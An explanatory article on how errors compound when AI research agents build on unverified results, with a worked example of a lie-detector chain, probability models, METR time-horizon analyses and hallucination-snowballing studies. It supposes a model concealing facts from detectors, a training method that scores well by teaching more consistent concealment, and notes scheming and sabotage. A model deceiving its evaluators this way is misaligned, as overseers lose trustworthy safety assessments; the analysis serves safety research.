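# Error accumulation when automated research builds on its own unverified results

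## What it means to build research on unverified results

Error accumulation in automated research, where AI systems do most of the work, is the spread of a mistake from one result to later results that rely on it. In a typical case, an AI system sorts several thousand answers from a language model into honest and dishonest ones, and consistently mislabels one kind of answer. Another system uses those labels to train a lie detector. The program then approves a training method because the detector flags fewer lies after the model is trained with it, and reports that the model is honest. That report may be false even if every step after the first worked as intended.

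Scientists have always had to rely on results they did not check themselves. An unverified result may well be true, but readers often cannot tell from the write-up whether it is sound. Each new result that uses a faulty one adds to the work that somebody will have to redo.

### Terms

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports research steps with little human direction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as one if it chooses its own next action in at least one stage of the research, which excludes systems that a human prompts through every step. Each research agent in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reads a survey of earlier methods, proposes a way to train an undesirable behaviour out of a small language model, writes the code, trains the model for about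 half an hour and posts the result where four other agents can use it.

A premise is an earlier result that a later result takes as true without checking it again. If an agent extends another agent's code because it ranks high on a shared leaderboard, the recorded score is a premise of the new work. A premise may have been checked properly when it was new, but conditions change. Agents keep lessons for later tasks in memory stores, and Ding and colleagues point out that each reuse of a lesson "silently reasserts a validation performed under different conditions". They call the growing backlog of checks audit debt.

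A dependency graph maps results, with an arrow from each premise to the results that use it. Researchers in most fields don't draw one. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that ordinary mathematical writing preserves the final results but compresses the deductions behind them, so readers can trace dependencies only through coarse citations. Lean, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check, records every premise a proof uses. Some research agents now keep a similar map of their own work. For example, the system in *EviGraph* (2026) maintains a graph that links hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims.

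Dependency depth is the number of results on the longest path from the raw evidence to a given conclusion. For example, the expansion rate of the universe has a depth of four. Astronomers measure the distances of nearby stars by parallax, use those distances to calibrate a class of pulsating stars, use the pulsating stars to calibrate a class of exploding stars, and use the exploding stars to calculate the expansion rate.

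A silent error is a mistake that goes undetected when it occurs and passes into later work. The term comes from large-scale computing, where Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, contrast it with a crash. Operators notice a crash at once, but a flipped bit in memory leaves the program running with a wrong number, and the error is detected only when a later step uses that number. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, describe a research equivalent in which a translation of a theorem into Lean omits an assumption or alters a quantifier but is still well-formed. Lean accepts the translation, and later work builds on a theorem that differs from the original.

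Verification is a check that could have failed if the result were wrong. For example, if a wrong solution is substituted back into a set of equations, at least one of them won't hold. A judgement that something looks right is weaker, because a reviewer who sees only the write-up may reach the same judgement whether or not the underlying data are sound. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers often have this problem because they work from the same evidence as the AI writer, so they confirm that the draft is consistent with itself but miss errors further upstream. Verification also tests only one property at a time, so in the case of the altered theorem, Lean can verify the proof without verifying the translation.

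A checkpoint is a point at which results are verified and saved, so that later work can restart from them. Computer engineers first used the word for saving alone, which works well against crashes but fails against silent errors, because a program may save a state that is already corrupt. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (Fasi, Langou and colleagues, 2015) explains that even keeping unlimited old copies would not help by itself, because nobody knows when the error occurred and therefore which copy is good. The remedy is to verify the state immediately before each save, or at least before the save to which the program will return. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar method for research. Its software applies each change to a private copy of the research record, carries the change through a dependency graph, checks rules that the whole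 record must satisfy, and then either saves a snapshot or rolls back. The paper warns that passing these automated checks is not scientific validation, since a record can satisfy every rule and still contain a false finding.

### Five results about one model

Suppose that research agents set out to establish whether a language model is honest, and produce five results.

| Result | Content | Premises | Depth |
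|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A test set whose labels mark each of the model's answers as honest or dishonest | None; it comes from raw transcripts | 1 |
| R2 | A dishonesty detector that learned from R1 | R1 | 2 |
| R3 | A training method that makes the model more honest, with R2 as the judge | R2 | 3 |
| R4 | A second detector, which also learned from R1, and its finding that the model is honest | R1 | 2 |
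| R5 | The conclusion that the model is honest | R3 and R4 | 4 |

R1 has real counterparts. One is Liars' Bench, a dataset that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train lie detectors. In one part of the dataset, a user asks the model whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The last condition matters because a lie is usually defined in this field as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have come to believe the claim or may have learned to repeat it by reflex.

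Labelling a statement as deceptive requires a judgement about what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. A model instructed to deceive may be playing a role, and it is unclear whether that counts as deception. A prompt may also change what the model believes during the conversation, which would make its false statement sincere.

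A fault could enter R1 when the agent compiles the test set. The agent asks the model each question again under neutral conditions. If the model repeats a false answer, the agent concludes that the model does not know the truth and labels the answer an honest mistake. This is correct when the model is ignorant, but a model that conceals a fact under every kind of questioning will also repeat its false answer, so its lies will enter R1 labeled "honest".

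R2's detector then learns not to flag consistent concealment. In R3, the agents try several training methods and keep the one that leads R2's detector to flag the fewest lies. A method that teaches the model to conceal more consistently can score as well as one that teaches it to tell the truth. R4's detector, trained on the same labels, misses the same lies, and R5 cites both papers.

R3 and R4 both depend on R1, but they look like separate evidence to a reader of R5 because one is a training experiment and the other a measurement, and different agents may have carried them out with different code. The second detector would help to reveal some faults, such as a programming fault specific to R2, but it doesn't protect against wrong labels. A fault like this, which makes several results wrong together, is a common-cause error. It matters most for a result like R5, which is the program's overall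 assessment of the whole body of results.

R3 is also close to current practice. The agents that Chen and colleagues built compete to raise a model's scores on public safety benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues name MASK as a benchmark for deception. Smith and colleagues use an example from MASK to ask whether a model in a fictional scenario is deceiving anyone or playing a role. Chen and colleagues reduce their reliance on any single test set by scoring each method on three to five benchmarks from distinct sources and keeping another hidden from the agents. That would catch a fault found in only one set of labels, but not a mistaken idea of what an honest answer looks like if the makers of all the benchmarks share it.

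### Three kinds of failure

A research program can fail because one of its results is itself false. R1 is such a result because its answers were mislabelled, and an agent could find the error by rechecking the transcripts with a better test of what the model knows.

A later result can also inherit a false premise. R2's code and statistics may be correct, and anyone who repeats the training on R1 may get much the same detector, yet the claim that it detects dishonesty is false. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this to become more common once research agents invent their own measures of whether an AI system is safe. A flaw in such a measure carries over to all later research that tries to improve the score.

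The remaining kind of failure can occur even when the earlier results are all correct. Suppose R1's labels are correct, but the model was instructed to tell every lie in it. R3 and R4 may then both be sound for instructed lies, though each leaves some doubt about whether these resemble lies a model might tell for its own reasons. R5 would be mistaken if it ignored this limit and concluded that the model is honest in general. It would also be mistaken if it treated the doubt shared by R3 and R4 as two independent doubts, which would be unlikely to both prove justified. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model has no hidden agenda. The papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but a much weaker one if they all assumed the same theory of how such models behave, even if each paper were correct within its stated uncertainty.

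Bowkis and colleagues divide failures into false individual outputs and faulty aggregation. Inheritance deserves its own category because it requires a different repair. A false R1 needs new labels. Withdrawing R1, which means ceasing to rely on it, requires reconsidering R2 through R5, though some of that work may only need to be rerun on the corrected test set. Faulty aggregation needs a better argument in R5, which repeating experiments can't provide.

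None of these failures requires an agent that intends to deceive. In the example, the model being studied may lie, but the agents studying it can reach R5 without any hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues set aside scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and argue that a research program could produce a convincing and badly wrong safety assessment even without scheming. Deliberate sabotage is a further danger.

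### What automation changes, and what it does not

The most obvious change is speed. In human science, months often pass before anyone builds on a result, and in that time other people read the paper, ask for the data, or try the method and fail. In Chen and colleagues' system, a method becomes available to the other agents as soon as its score reaches the shared forum, and each agent checks the leaderboard before its next attempt. Agents can therefore build on a faulty result before any person has seen it.

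The volume of results to check also grows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents produce far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them. They therefore require each agent to write a short paper on its method before training begins, so that a person can at least follow what it tried and why. These papers make the methods easier to check but don't verify them. Rasheed and colleagues expect a similar shift across research, where reports take little effort to produce and the slow part is tracing each claim to its supporting evidence. People also tend to hurry when they have many such reports to review.

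Automation also lets long chains of dependent results form without a person reading the intermediate ones. Human scientists take premises on trust too, but a person wrote each one and usually a few others read it. Where agents publish papers for one another in a shared archive, as in the systems described in *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), a person may read only the final report. In the example, that person would see R5 and perhaps glance at R3 and R4, which are still two or three steps from the labels in R1.

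Finally, the same model can fill several roles, as in the system of Chen and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.8 powers both the researchers and the monitor that approves their code. A separate program computes the scores, so the monitor cannot simply award a good one, though some of the benchmarks rely on a language model to grade answers. Still, if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, it may do so in both roles. Human researchers who trained under the same teacher also share blind spots, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that identical weights, training processes and data add a further source of correlation that human research lacks.

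Careful reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion, whether a person or a machine does the reasoning. Human science also has long chains of reasoning that nobody has checked from end to end. Nie and colleagues point to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which is spread across hundreds of papers and books. The proof still had a gap in one case for more than two decades after mathematicians announced the classification, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in a two-volume work.

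Mathematicians could tolerate the wait. Bowkis and colleagues say that science in general can recover in this way, because researchers who build on a mistaken idea run into trouble and revise it. This happens quickly in fields such as physics, where tests are easy, and less reliably in fields such as psychology, where they are hard. An overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe to deploy leaves less room for such recovery, because the first clear sign that R5 was false could be the harm that R5 was supposed to rule out.

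## How error probabilities combine along a chain of results

The simplest model of error accumulation gives every step the same chance of failure. Suppose each result is unsound with probability e when its premises are sound, and always unsound when any premise is unsound. The first result in the chain is sound with probability 1 − e. The second is sound only if the first is sound and the agent producing the second makes no mistake, which has probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). Each further result multiplies the probability by 1 − e, so a conclusion that needs all n results is sound with probability (1 − e)^n.

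| Error rate per result | 5 results | 20 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.003% |

With an error rate of e per result, the chance of a sound conclusion falls to one half after about 0.69/e results. This is 69 results at an error rate of 1%, but only 13 or 14 at 5%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles how long the chain can be for the same chance of a sound conclusion. To be 90% sure of a conclusion that depends on 100 results, a program would need an error rate of about 0.1% per result.

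A conclusion is sound if there is no mistake anywhere in its support. An unsound conclusion may still be true by luck, as R5 would be if the labels in R1 were wrong but the model happened to be honest. If unsound support still gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, a chain of 20 results, each with a 5% chance of error, gives a true answer about 68% of the time, although its support is sound only 36% of the time.

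### The five-result example

The exponent n counts the conclusion and every result it depends on, and it can exceed the dependency depth. For example, R5 has a depth of four, but its n is five. Suppose each of the five results has a 5% chance of containing a new mistake.

If R5 needs both the training experiment (R3) and the second detector's finding (R4), all five results must be sound. The probability that every result so far is sound is 0.95 for R1, 0.903 through R2, 0.857 through R3, 0.815 through R4, and 0.774 through R5.

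If either R3 or R4 is enough to support R5, the calculation has to treat R1 separately, because both routes start there:

1. Given a sound R1, the route through R3 works if R2 and R3 are both sound, which has probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. It fails with probability 0.0975.
2. Given a sound R1, the route through R4 fails with probability 0.05.
3. Both routes fail with probability 0.0975 × 0.05 = 0.0049, so at least one works with probability 0.9951.
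4. R1 and R5 must also be sound, so the overall figure is 0.95 × 0.9951 × 0.95 = 0.898.

If R5 relied on R4 alone, it would be sound with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, so the training experiment adds only about four percentage points. Nearly all the remaining risk lies in R1 and in R5's own reasoning. Even a hundred more experiments on the same labels could not raise the probability above 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Using a separate test set for each route, with independent faults, would raise it to 0.937.

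### How far one flaw spreads

The chain formula gives how likely a single conclusion is to be correct. A program's managers may also want to know how many results one flaw will eventually affect. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate this, and nobody has fitted it to a real research program.

Suppose that k later results would use each flawed result unless somebody catches the flaw first, which happens with probability d. On average, one flawed result then produces k(1 − d) new ones. Flaws multiply from one generation of results to the next if that number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for the number of people each patient infects.

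| | k = 3, d = 0.6 | k = 3, d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| New flawed results per flawed result | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Average number in the tenth generation | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| Average total after ten generations, with the original | 32 | 6.9 |

A modest difference in the quality of checking thus determines whether, on average, a flaw dies out or grows without limit. Individual flaws vary widely, however. With d = 0.6, checks catch 60% of original flaws immediately, and about 82% eventually disappear along with all their descendants. The remaining 18% or so account for the growth. A program could therefore go through many harmless mistakes before one spread widely, and its managers might conclude from the harmless ones that their checks were good enough.

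If k results use each flawed one, checks have to catch a share of flaws, d, greater than 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 67% for three results, 75% for four, and 90% for ten. For example, if all four of the other agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's system built on each faulty method, the checks would have to catch more than 75% of such faults. In practice k and d probably aren't independent. People may examine a heavily used result more closely, which raises d, but agents may also trust it more because others have used it.

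### Errors in measured quantities

Many results are measurements, which are off by some amount rather than simply right or wrong. When a calculation adds n measurements, how the total error grows with n depends on whether the individual errors are in the same direction.

Independent random errors partly cancel. Their variances add, so n errors of typical size s give a total error of typical size s√n. Biases in the same direction don't cancel, so n biases of size b add up to nb. If a hundred measurements are added together and each has an error of one millimetre, the total is typically off by 10 millimetres if the errors are random and by 100 if they are all in the same direction. Small percentage errors combine in much the same way when results are multiplied, as in the distance measurements used to calculate the expansion rate of the universe. Three calibrations with random errors of 2%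 each give a combined error of about 3.5%, but three biases of 2% in the same direction give about 6%.

A bias too small to notice in any one measurement can still dominate the error in a sum of many. Suppose each measurement has a random error of 5 units and a bias of 1. In a sum of 25 measurements, the random error and the bias each contribute 25 units. In a sum of 100, the random error contributes 50 units and the bias 100. Averaging more measurements shrinks the random error but leaves a shared bias unchanged.

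A recent reanalysis of AI evaluation data illustrates the difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in them and found that the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

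The estimated rate at which horizons double was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor cancels when one model is compared with another. An error that varies with task length would not cancel, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

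### LeCun's argument about generated text

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun applied the chain formula to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun assumed that each token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text never returns. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as answers get longer. He concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign of the models.

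One reply is that e may be tiny. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work out 24 separate arithmetic expressions. It used about 1,300 tokens per attempt and got all 24 right 99.9% of the time. On LeCun's formula, that is roughly one fatal mistake per million tokens, so the model could write several hundred thousand tokens before its chance of success fell to one half. Harder work would give a higher rate than these easy expressions, but the formula alone can't show that the answers people want are too long for a model to get right.

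Critics also object to the idea that one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Most sentences have many acceptable wordings, so only a few tokens decide whether the answer is right. A model can also write a wrong intermediate step and then correct it. If the full text ends in a correct answer, it is still in the set of correct answers despite the wrong step, so e has to mean the probability of a mistake from which the model won't recover. That probability is lower than the rate of visible mistakes and much harder to measure.

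Finally, even if no mistake is repaired, the chance of success approaches zero only if the error rate stays high enough for long enough. If the error rate were 5% divided by the square of the token's position (5% at the first token, 1.25% at the second, 0.56% at the third), the chance of an entirely correct text would stay above 91% at any length. Nobody has shown that real error rates fall this fast, and they can also rise, because a language model that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on the formula's assumption about how error rates behave over long pieces of work.

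### Ord's half-life

METR tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours (Kwa et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. On his account, an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This constant chance of failure, called a hazard rate, makes success fall exponentially with task length, just as a constant e does in the chain formula. Each agent therefore has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

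The account predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

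Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% chance at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizons of AI models should be about a third of their 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues put them at a quarter to a sixth.

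Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter, κ, that lets the hazard change over the course of a task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task. Ord accepted the finding and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

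The two curves differ most at the extremes. The table gives the figures for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

Premises in a long research program need the reliability in the bottom row, where the data are least informative. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Small analytical choices affect even the 50% horizons. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered them by up to 20% for recent models.

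### Why the curves cannot settle the matter

A falling hazard curve can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, so it does not show that an agent gets safer as it works. Suppose that an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a constant 10% chance on the other half. It completes 63% of ten-minute tasks. If one constant rate produced that result, the agent would complete about 10% of fifty-minute tasks, but it actually completes 30%, nearly all of them from the easier half. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would therefore show a declining hazard, although the hazard on each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

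METR's tasks differ in how likely a model is to succeed on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks.

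Zhao proves a general version of the point. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, provided that tasks differ suitably in difficulty. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities, but repeated runs of the same task can, because their agreement shows how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, as expected if errors compound. Evidence of a rising hazard was weaker in the later data, and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

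This analysis works only if the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic. Each chain starts from a known number, and every step multiplies the previous answer by one number from a list and adds another. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 24 more steps to do. Three further experiments gave the same result, including one with a model from another developer, gpt-oss-20b.

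In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was much more likely to fail at the same steps when the task was longer. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 if the task stopped at step 24, and 13.4% failed in those steps if it continued to step 48. For this model, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Errors also accumulated faster as a run went on. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the pilot, it was lower than that by 49.5 percentage points on average.

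When Zhao gave the model the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. This may be because the lists were shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was absent, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, restarting from a checkpoint may lower the rate of new errors as well as remove old ones. But somebody has to verify the intermediate value, which is easy in arithmetic and often hard in research.

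### Rates differ between kinds of work

The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to the number of places where an agent can fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. If the chance of failure per minute of human time were constant, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of thirty-minute ones. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

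Research also mixes steps that a computer can check with steps that need judgement. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended its earlier tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve rapidly but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the running example, training a detector on R1 resembles coding. Deciding which of a model's answers count as lies is closer to the work that models did badly, and every other result depends on it. A single average value of e would therefore understate the risk at R1 and overstate it at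 R2.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison depends on how Naam matched the models and on what the companies counted as a task, but a gap this large would be hard to explain if the same error rate applied to benchmark tasks and internal work.

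### Independence, repair and essential steps

The chain formula also treats errors at different steps as independent. Suppose that half of all programs have an error rate of 1% and half have 9%, so that the average is still 5%. A conclusion that depends on 100 results is then sound in 18% of programs, not 0.6%, because about 37% of the low-error programs succeed and almost none of the high-error ones do. When errors cluster, more chains avoid them, so the formula underestimates how often a conclusion that needs every result is sound. It overestimates this for a conclusion with several alternative routes, because a single shared cause can introduce errors into all of them.

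Errors often seem to cluster in long agent runs. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and describe independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline for comparison. One study in the survey found signs of strain in coding agents' work before they failed, which would not happen if steps failed independently. In another, Vending-Bench, models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. The capable ones made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model filling its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that outcomes tend to be either fine or disastrous, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.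 A program's average error rate is then a poor guide to whether a particular run has gone wrong.

If later work finds and fixes a share r of mistakes before they reach the conclusion, the effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − r). With e = 5% and r = 80%, a conclusion from 100 results is sound 37% of the time instead of 0.6%. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 failed runs, about half from an early GPT-4 model and half from a newer one, and found the newer model much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. A silent error, such as a mislabelled dataset, gives no such feedback when it occurs, so an agent's skill at repairing failed code may be a poor guide to r for these errors.

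Not every result in a program is essential to its final conclusion. If agents produce 100 results with a 5% error rate, but the conclusion needs only 12 of them, it has a 54% chance of being sound. Mistakes in the other 88 waste effort without affecting the conclusion. Counting only the listed premises can also overstate the chance that a conclusion is sound, because it may depend on software, datasets and benchmarks that no paper in the program lists. The probability that each of these is correct must also be multiplied in, and it may be low if everyone assumed that somebody else had checked.

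## Why language models stand by their own earlier mistakes

The chain formula treats errors as independent, but a language model that has made one mistake is often more likely to make another. It chooses each token by estimating what is likely to follow the text in its context, which includes any false claim it has already written. In the human writing that models learn from, writers usually support what they have just asserted rather than retract it, so the model is more likely to justify a false claim than to correct it.

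Writing a claim down can also remove any sign of the model's uncertainty. A model that rates "Yes" and "No" almost equally likely still has to write one of them, and the text doesn't show how close the choice was. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes an experiment in which models gave a confidence estimate with their first answer and another after receiving advice. When a model could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer rose without any relevant new information, and it was less likely to change the answer after contrary advice.

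### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the pattern its name. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In hallucination snowballing, the model justifies one false statement with others that it can recognise as false when it sees them alone. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

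- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The correct answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The correct answer was always no.
- Can a traveller get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities? The correct answer was always no.

A model cannot test a large number for factors or trace a route in the single step it takes to produce one token. Yet GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time. The opening word was in effect a guess, and the explanation that followed had to fit it. GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%. When asked about 9677, for example, GPT-4 answered that it was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

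Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model, in a new session, whether the false claim from each wrong explanation was true, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of them. But the second question was easier than the first, because testing one factor takes a single division. The new session could therefore show that a justification was wrong without giving the right answer. A general habit of answering "No" could also have produced both the original error and the later rejection on the prime numbers, but not on the other two sets, where the original errors were all "Yes".

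Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before they answered. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to 10% or less on the prime questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims, because a mistake in an early reasoning step could start the same process. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, then made up a third to match its count.

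### One false claim after another

Current frontier models usually reason before they answer, so the 2023 accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long factual answers instead. Open models from the Qwen3 family, with explicit reasoning switched off, answered open-ended questions on 401 topics. Claude, with access to web search, split each answer into single factual claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one. A value of 1 would mean that the previous claim made no difference.

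| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed answers) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed answers) | Relative risk, mixed answers | Relative risk, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

The figures for all answers partly reflect the difficulty of the topic. A model that knows nothing about an obscure person will make one false claim after another even if none of them causes the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the analysis on mixed answers, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim. The relative risks shrank but stayed above 1 at every size. This control may not fully remove the effect of topic difficulty, since a model may know about a person's career but not their childhood, and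 its errors would then cluster within a single answer. It may also overcorrect, because it excludes answers in which every claim was false, and these could include the worst snowballs.

The relative risk of an error following another error rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes from this that bigger models snowball faster. But in the three larger models, a preceding error raised the chance of another by about the same amount, 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio rose because errors after supported claims became rarer. The smallest model made so many of those errors that its relative risk could not have exceeded 1.35. The 8-billion-parameter model was less likely than the smallest one to make an error, whether or not the preceding claim was supported. Model size changes how much a reviewer can infer about the next claim from one error. In the largest model, a preceding error raised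 the risk from 29% to 50%, so a reviewer who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to check the claims after it.

The trend does not show how a frontier model would behave, because the main analysis only covered models up to 8 billion parameters, and they wrote from memory, without tools or explicit reasoning. In a smaller check on 32 prompts, with each model always choosing its most likely token, the relative risk was 1.79 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2.14 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

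Chakrabarti also measured how accuracy changes over the course of an answer, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The largest Qwen3 model's error rate started at 11% and rose about two and a half times by the end, while the smallest model's started at 63% and rose by about a seventh. The large model deteriorated faster but was far more accurate at the end. Snowballing would produce this pattern, but so would stating the best-known facts first.

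Follow-on errors were also harder to detect. The model's uncertainty about its next token jumped at the first false claim but fell by half within about one token. Semantic entropy, a common detection method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its scores were 28–34% lower on the false claims that followed than on the first one. A program that relies on a model's uncertainty to detect errors may therefore catch the first false claim but miss the later ones.

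### Planting errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones, rather than merely precede them, by changing the model's history. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave it one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with totals of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A model that correctly added the new number to a wrong total still counted as right, so any fall in accuracy came from new mistakes.

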